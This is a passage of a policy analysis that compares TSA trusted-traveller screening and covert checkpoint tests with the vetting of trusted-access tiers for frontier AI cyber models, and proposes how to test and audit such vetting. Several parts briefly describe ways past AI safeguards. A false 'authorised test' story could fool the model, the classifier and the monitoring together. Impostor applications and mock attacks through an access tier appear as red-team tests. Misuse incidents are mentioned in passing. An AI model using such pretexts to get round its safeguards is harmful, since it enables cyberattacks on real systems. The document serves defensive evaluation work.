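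In the summer of 2016, the TSA studied a successor scheme that combined the process with dogs. It gave the design and results to GAO in late 2017. GAO judged the design sound, but its public summary does not give the results. The first whole-system study that met GAO's standards therefore took place more than three years after the TSA began sending unvetted passengers to lighter screening.

Stewart and Mueller (2016) estimated that Managed Inclusion had little effect on security either way. But their model includes the layers, so the estimate does not rebut Roth's criticism.

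### Undercover tests at checkpoints

The best evidence on checkpoints comes from tests in which people try to carry forbidden items through them. In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported leaked results of such tests by the inspector general's office. Testers got banned items through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*.

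The government has never officially confirmed the number. GBH's *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015) reports that government officials confirmed it to CNN, but that the secretary of homeland security declined to do so publicly because the results were classified. DHS OIG's unclassified summary (2015) omits even the number of tests. The newspaper report refers to dozens of airports, but Roth testified that his office had tested eight.

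Roth said the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, who tried to get through the whole checkpoint under real conditions instead of testing one machine or procedure. The airports varied in size and some used private screeners, but the results were consistent at all of them. Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said some layers of security were "simply missing".

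With only three detections in 70 attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, if the sample was representative. Even 12% is far below the 30% that Stewart and Mueller assumed three years later. With a 5% detection rate, attackers in their model succeed 9.4% of the time, over a third more often than they estimated.

Homeland security officials replied that airports had other layers of security, some of them unseen. This is a fair point about the whole system, because the tests began with a person who had already reached the checkpoint with a weapon, so they could not measure how many plots the police stop earlier or how many people decide not to try. The officials' reply is less reassuring about the checkpoint itself, where PreCheck reduces screening.

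The problem also persisted over time. In a 2013 test at Newark, an investigator with a fake bomb on his body got through both a metal detector and a pat-down. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again found weaknesses in the equipment and in screeners' performance. The OIG also found no improvement in checked-bag screening between 2009 and 2014, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million on equipment and training.

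### Why an absence of attacks proves little

Terrorists have not successfully attacked an American airliner since 2001, which Stewart and Mueller cite as support for their finding that the risk is low. The risk has been low, but the record does not show how much screening contributed to that.

The reason is that attempts are rare. Stewart and Mueller put the historical rate of attempts to smuggle a bomb into an aircraft cabin in the United States at one in 30 years. They also use a deliberately cautious rate of 15% a year, which accounts for the shoe bomber of 2001 and the underwear bomber of 2009, who both boarded abroad. If attempts happen at random, the chance of 16 years without a successful attack is as follows:

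| Rate of attempts | No security at all | Security stops half | Security stops 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One in 30 years** | 59% | 77% | 96% |
| **15% a year** | 9% | 30% | 85% |

At the lower rate, the country would probably have had a clean record even with no security. The record is better evidence at the higher rate, but it still isn't enough to distinguish a system that stops 93% of attacks from one that stops 85%.

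Deterrence makes it harder to judge whether screening works. There may be few attempts because terrorists expect to fail, in which case screening has prevented attacks that never began. But terrorists may also prefer other targets, or there may be very few of them. Stewart and Mueller count 124 Islamist plots in the United States since 2001, none of them aimed at airliners there. According to the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough*, GAO criticised the TSA for having no way to evaluate how far its layers deter attacks.

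A quiet record in a trusted tier is weaker evidence still, because the company may never hear of the misuse.

### Tests of AI safeguards

No test in the public record has had outsiders try to pass vetting, use a trusted tier for an attack and avoid detection, which would be the AI equivalent of the 2015 checkpoint tests. Each published test covers one part of the system.

Many of the tests by government institutes, such as those on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, measure what a model can do with its cyber safeguards off, so they don't show whether the safeguards work.

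The US government tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and judged them favourably. This verdict is more valuable than a company's own because it comes from outside, but it includes no success rate and applies only to those two models at that time. It also does not cover the vetting of the people for whom Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

Anthropic's results are more precise but narrower. It trained a classifier after the Amazon researchers' discovery, and the classifier's 99% blocking rate comes from testing one layer against a known method, much as the TSA tested dogs and swabs separately. The next attacker may find a different method. Anthropic's tests of simple tricks suggest that its safeguards are a real obstacle to casual attackers, but skilled attackers will also try more sophisticated methods.

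None of these results shows whether the layers are independent, and there is some reason to think they are not. The same false story about an authorised test could get past the model, the classifier and the monitoring software. A useful experiment would record which attacks get past the first layer and measure how many of those the second layer catches, instead of testing each layer on a fresh set of attacks.

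### Misuse reports and known incidents

Incidents are unplanned tests of the whole system. No check stopped the activity at the start of the state-sponsored campaign of 2025, the Discord group's use of Claude Mythos Preview, or the UK AI Security Institute's runaway test of July 2026. But these incidents are a biased sample, because attempts that a classifier blocks immediately rarely make the news. Only the 2025 campaign was an attack by an outsider through a commercial service, and it happened before the current tiers existed.

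Reports of banned accounts don't show how many attackers the company missed. Forty bans could mean that monitoring caught 80% of 50 attackers or 4% of 1,000. If the number of bans doubles the next year, monitoring may have improved or attackers may have become more common. The large reseller networks that Anthropic exposed in February 2026 could be evidence for or against its monitoring, since the company found them, but only after they had grown to tens of thousands of accounts.

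### Measured outcomes of the 2026 programmes

The figures AI companies have published about their access programmes are mostly counts of what defenders achieved, such as the vulnerabilities Glasswing's partners found and the open-source patches Anthropic has confirmed.

These benefits help to justify giving defenders access, but they are not evidence that vetting kept attackers out. If one of the partners employed a spy who copied every unpatched flaw, the count of vulnerabilities would be the same, even though the programme had given an enemy a list of targets. A high count could even accompany weaker security if the company reached it by admitting more people with less care.

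The number of confirmed patches is the stronger evidence, but some of those flaws would have been found without the programme. Estimating what restricted access added would require comparing the partners' results with those of similar organisations that had only the default service. That would be difficult now because the first partners were among the largest technology and security companies.

Evidence that screening works would include the share of approved accounts that misused their access, how long the misuse lasted before the company noticed, and how many known intrusions investigators traced to those accounts. The guidance that Anthropic and OpenAI give applicants contains none of these figures.

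US border data come closer to filling the gap in evidence, because they compare trusted travellers with ordinary ones. California's drug figures for SENTRI, a trusted-traveller programme, make it look better than it is because officers search members less. An AI company that records confirmed misuse could calculate the same ratio for its tiers and its default service. It would have to correct for the same bias, because a trusted tier has weaker blocks and so gives attackers fewer chances to trigger an alert.

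## Testing and auditing a screening programme

A company has to decide whether its vetting is good enough before it has any figures on misuse. The TSA had the same problem when it considered letting private firms choose passengers for PreCheck. In January 2013 it invited firms to propose ways of assessing travellers using non-government data, according to the Congressional Research Service. The firms could use any legally available data service, so their methods might differ, and the TSA needed a way to compare their results.

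Andrew Cox of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, set out some options in a talk, *Determining Risk Thresholds for TSA's Risk Based Security PreScreening* (2014). He stressed that the options were theoretical, that the TSA had decided nothing and that all his numbers were invented.

### Ways to decide when screening is good enough

A vendor must **at least match the current performance** of PreCheck's prescreening. This protects against decline only if someone has measured the existing system. An AI company opening its first trusted tier has no existing process to match, but one that is replacing its process can run the old and new versions on the same applications and compare the results.

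**Derive the standard from the other layers.** The planner estimates how many attackers the rest of the system stops, then works out how accurate prescreening must be to keep the total from getting worse. In the earlier worked example for AI, 3% of attackers succeeded under the stricter default and 35% succeeded once inside the trusted tier. If every attacker applies, vetting can admit at most a share *a* without exceeding the old success rate of 5%:

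**3% + a × (35% − 3%) = 5%, so a = 6.25%**

Vetting must therefore reject about 94% of attackers. This target is only as accurate as the estimates for the other layers, and it is too low if impostors who fool the reviewers are also unusually good at evading monitoring.

A screening programme can be fitted to the available resources. Under this approach, the TSA would calculate how many staff it could spare for the highest-risk passengers while keeping queues within its limits. An AI company could likewise give its most experienced reviewers the riskiest applications. This is a sensible way to divide reviewers' time, but it doesn't set a minimum level of screening. If the number of attackers doubled, the company would still meet its standard with the same reviewer hours.

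One way to certify vendors is to test them all on the same records, an option Cox called "Rising Tide". The records represent both adversaries and ordinary travellers, and vendors share their scores but not their algorithms. The lowest score in each round becomes the minimum for certification.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 8.5 | 2.3 | 19.5 | 2.3 |
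| **Round 2** | 9.5 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 |

Cox argued that this would make collusion harder and would penalise the weakest vendor only if it got worse. But vendor C's score falls by a third between the rounds and it still passes easily. The first minimum is also only the worst vendor's score, which may be far too low.

### Three vendors and 400 records

Cox's imaginary test set contains 372 low-risk people and 28 high-risk ones. Each vendor decides whom to include in PreCheck.

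| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk people included** | 260 | 325 | 223 |
| **Low-risk people excluded** | 112 (30%) | 47 (13%) | 149 (40%) |
| **High-risk people excluded** | 22 | 7 | 26 |
| **High-risk people included** | 6 (21%) | 21 (75%) | 2 (7%) |
| **Odds ratio** | 8.5 | 2.3 | 19.5 |

Like some other aviation sources, Cox uses "positive" to mean "included".

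The odds ratio compares a vendor's odds of including a low-risk person with its odds of including a high-risk one. For vendor A:

**(260 ÷ 112) ÷ (6 ÷ 22) = 2.32 ÷ 0.27 = 8.5**

A vendor that could not tell the two groups apart would score 1. The ratio does not depend on how many high-risk people are in the test, which matters because they make up 7% of Cox's records, a far larger share than at any airport.

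But the odds ratio does not show which mistakes a vendor makes. Vendor C scores 19.5 by excluding 40% of low-risk people and including 7% of high-risk ones. A vendor that excluded 7% of low-risk people and included 40% of high-risk ones would also score 19.5. A vendor could meet the second-round minimum of 9.5 while including 91% of high-risk people, if it also included 99% of low-risk ones.

Cox also lists the F1 score as a possible measure. It is twice the number of correct positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. On his table, B scores 0.91, A 0.82 and C 0.75, the reverse of their order by odds ratio. B scores highest because nearly all the records are low-risk and it includes most of them. If "positive" meant "threat" instead, A would score 0.27, C 0.26 and B 0.17.

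The best choice depends on how much more harmful it is to admit an attacker than to refuse an honest applicant. At the earlier base rate of one attacker in 2,000 applicants, vendor C is best if admitting an attacker is more than about 1,400 times as harmful. Vendor A is best if the ratio is between about 770 and 1,400, and admitting everyone is best if it is lower. Vendor B is never the best choice, because using A's check on a random 42% of applicants and admitting the rest would refuse as many honest people as B does but stop a third of the attackers instead of a quarter.

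The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, criticises aviation security officials for leaving this trade-off unstated. Their thresholds imply that some number of errors of one kind is worth accepting to avoid one of the other, but that ratio may not maximise safety or be acceptable to everyone affected. An AI company should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error and write down the ratio behind those limits.

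### Authorised test applications

Cox's method needs applicants whose true status the tester knows. An AI company cannot get them from its own records, because many of the attackers it knows about are those its reviewers caught, so a test on past cases would make the reviewers look better than they are. The company therefore has to create test applicants itself.

In an authorised test application, someone poses as a customer with the company's written permission, without the reviewers knowing it is a test. Testers might apply through a newly registered company with tidy paperwork, submit a genuine passport on behalf of somebody else, or reapply after a refusal with a different description of their work. The company needs legal advice first, because forging an identity document is a crime even in a test. It should also recruit honest applicants with short track records, such as independent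 researchers, to find out how often reviewers wrongly refuse them.

Some tests should continue after the tester is admitted. The tester would attempt a mock attack through the access tier on a server that the company owns, and record which layer of protection, if any, stopped it. Like the undercover tests at airports, these tests measure how well the scheme handles the tricks that testers try, but not how many real attackers apply or what other tricks they know.

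### How many tests are enough

Small samples limit what any of these tests can show. Vendor C admits 2 of 28 high-risk people, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. For vendor A, which admits 6 of 28, the range is about 8% to 41%. These ranges overlap too much to establish that C is better than A at keeping threats out, but the test does show that both are better than B, whose range is about 55% to 89%.

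The next table shows how many test applications a company needs to be 95% confident that vetting admits no more than 6.25% of a given kind of impostor, the limit derived above.

| Impostors admitted | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| **0** | 47 |
| **1** | 75 |

A company would need about 435 test applications before a change to its screening and 435 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the admission rate for impostors from 10% to 5%. Few companies could run that many realistic impostors through a process that takes two weeks. They can still learn from a handful of tests, because the admission of even one crude fake exposes a fault that needs fixing, but they should not present a handful of refusals as a success rate.

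### Second reviews, audits and blocked work

In a blind second review, a second reviewer judges some of the applications without seeing the first decision. If the two reviewers disagree on 40 of 500 files, the outcome for 8% of those applicants depended on who read the file. One researcher describes such an inconsistency in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Anthropic approved him at once, but OpenAI's verification kept failing. OpenAI did approve a colleague on his team, after several tries on different devices. A person reviewing both files afresh could have told OpenAI whether the applicants differed or the software was at fault.

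Second reviews also give a rough estimate of how many frauds both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 fraudulent applications in a batch, the other finds 10, and 8 of these were found by both. Together they have found 14. If they spot frauds independently, the batch contains about 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, so they missed about one. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to accept the same forged certificates, which is quite likely.

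**Random audits of approved accounts.** In the earlier example, 32 of 89,960 approved accounts were compromised after a year. A random audit of 1,000 accounts would have a 70% chance of including none of them. Even if the auditors recognised every case of misuse and found none in the sample, about 270 of the approved accounts could still be compromised. Random audits are much better at finding common faults. If 5% of approved files lack a required document, a sample of 100 files is almost certain to include at least one. The same audit can find former employees who still have access.

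Auditors can review only activity for which logs still exist. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI platforms can apply after training, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. The standard period on Google's Vertex AI platform is 90 days, or 60 for some models, including Claude Mythos. An annual audit with only 30 days of logs would cover about 8% of the year's activity. Auditors should therefore sample the logs every month and keep each sample until they no longer need it.

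To measure how much legitimate work its safeguards wrongly block, the company asks approved users for examples of their work, and outside security professionals decide which tasks are legitimate. The company then runs the legitimate ones through its safeguards whenever it changes a model or classifier. It should count other disruptions as well as outright blocks. OpenAI distinguishes refusals by the model from system-level safety messages, which may block, slow or reroute a request. Some approved users also get standard safeguards because an administrator has enabled the wrong project, a problem that better classifiers will not fix.

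Legitimate tasks are plentiful, so this measurement can be fairly precise. About 1,800 tasks are enough to measure a 5% block rate to within one percentage point. But the sample leaves out work that users have stopped attempting because the safeguards blocked it too often.

### What companies should report

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but this rate cannot be applied to all bans, because people banned by mistake are probably more likely to appeal. The report does not give separate figures for the vetted tiers.

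A report on a trusted tier could use the same format:

| Figure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Admissions and refusals**, by tier and type of applicant | Groups that struggle to get in | Refusals fall if discouraged people stop applying |
| **Appeals and overturned decisions** | Mistakes that applicants can prove | Some people give up without appealing |
| **Revocations**, by reason | Stolen accounts, lapsed security, deliberate misuse | A rise may mean more misuse or better monitoring |
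| **Confirmed misuse**, with the time taken to find it | Failures the company has noticed | It omits misuse nobody has found |
| **Test applications**, with the number and type | The chance that a given kind of impostor gets in | Easy tests produce good results |
| **Legitimate work blocked** | The burden on approved users | It omits work they no longer attempt |

Companies should publish counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see when a rate is based on only three cases. The highest tier may have few members, so reporting annual totals for it would make it harder to identify a customer from a single revocation.

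A company that reports only the speed and volume of its screening will tend to improve those measures. The Congressional Research Service observed that the TSA, at least in public, emphasised measures of PreCheck's efficiency over measures of its security.

### Who should run the tests

The company knows its systems and can examine sessions without giving customers' secrets to anyone else. But strict vetting costs it business, and a failed test damages its reputation, so it has reasons to choose easy tests and keep quiet about bad results. Its testers should at least not report to the people who run vetting or sales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

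A shared industry body could send the same test applicants to every company, as Cox proposed for vendors, and pool what each company learns about real impostors. It could also reduce the pressure on companies to relax vetting to win customers. But its members would pay for it, and they might prefer a minimum standard that the worst of them can meet.

Four Comcast employees make a broader case for shared rules in an essay for Aspen Digital. They argue that individual AI companies should not decide alone who gets advanced access, because no company knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on, and unexplained choices favour some firms over their competitors. They suggest that government advisory committees, industry councils or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could convene the effort. Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which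 researchers report flaws privately and give the maker time to fix them. Comcast runs communications networks and would probably qualify for access under the criteria they propose.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives another reason for a common standard. Without one, each AI company negotiates alone with the government and is easier to pressure.

Government has intelligence about real attackers that companies lack, and it can compel companies to give it access to their records. It also has conflicts of interest. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, so the officials who take part in those reviews should not audit the resulting decisions.

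The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar objection to Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the classified cyber test and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, though Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

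These centres would be independent of AI companies but less so of the government, because the agencies whose judgement they would check also pay them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* suggests creating a new centre to analyse models, with access to their training data and internal design. Both proposals are for assessing models, and an auditor of vetting would need different material, mainly application files, reviewers' notes and account logs.

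The three kinds of tester can divide the work. Companies are best placed to run second reviews and measure blocked work, because they can do both every week. A shared body should run the test applications, since it can compare companies and has less reason to be lenient with any of them. An assessor with a security clearance who had no part in the admissions should audit the decisions for the highest tier and report to both the government and the public.

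### Secret and published criteria

The argument for secrecy is that attackers could use published rules to evade screening. An attacker who knows that a business registration must be a year old can register a business and wait, and one who knows which combination of answers triggers a closer look can avoid giving those answers. Test records also stop being useful once the people being tested have seen them. Secrecy is further justified for the classified benchmark under the executive order because its tasks might teach someone how to attack a system.

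Secret criteria, such as those for the US government's "trusted partner" list, prevent honest applicants and outside critics from knowing how access is decided. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. Those systems have published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. RUSI makes a similar comparison with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under powers set out in published law.

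Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether screening works. The Congressional Research Service said secrecy was one reason that suitable measures of the TSA's risk-based programmes were hard to find.

Whether to publish the vetting criteria depends on the tier. In the earlier pool of 100,000 applicants, suppose publishing helps attackers prepare, so that vetting admits 12% of them instead of 10%. Suppose it also helps honest applicants send the right documents, so that their refusal rate falls from 10% to 5%. The company then admits one more attacker and about 5,000 more honest users. Publishing is worthwhile unless admitting an attacker does more than about 5,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest applicant. These numbers are invented, but this reasoning favours publishing the criteria for malware analysis and being more careful with those for testing power grids, where an attacker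 could do more harm.

A company can keep parts of its screening programme secret. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for the government's "trusted partners" based on the functions they perform, and the Aspen Digital essay distinguishes visible rules from sensitive technical details. For a trusted tier, a company should publish who is eligible, what evidence they need, why they could lose access and how they can appeal. Anthropic already publishes much of this. A company can keep its scoring weights, triggers for extra checks and test applications secret, provided that an outside auditor can read them and report whether the company follows its own rules.
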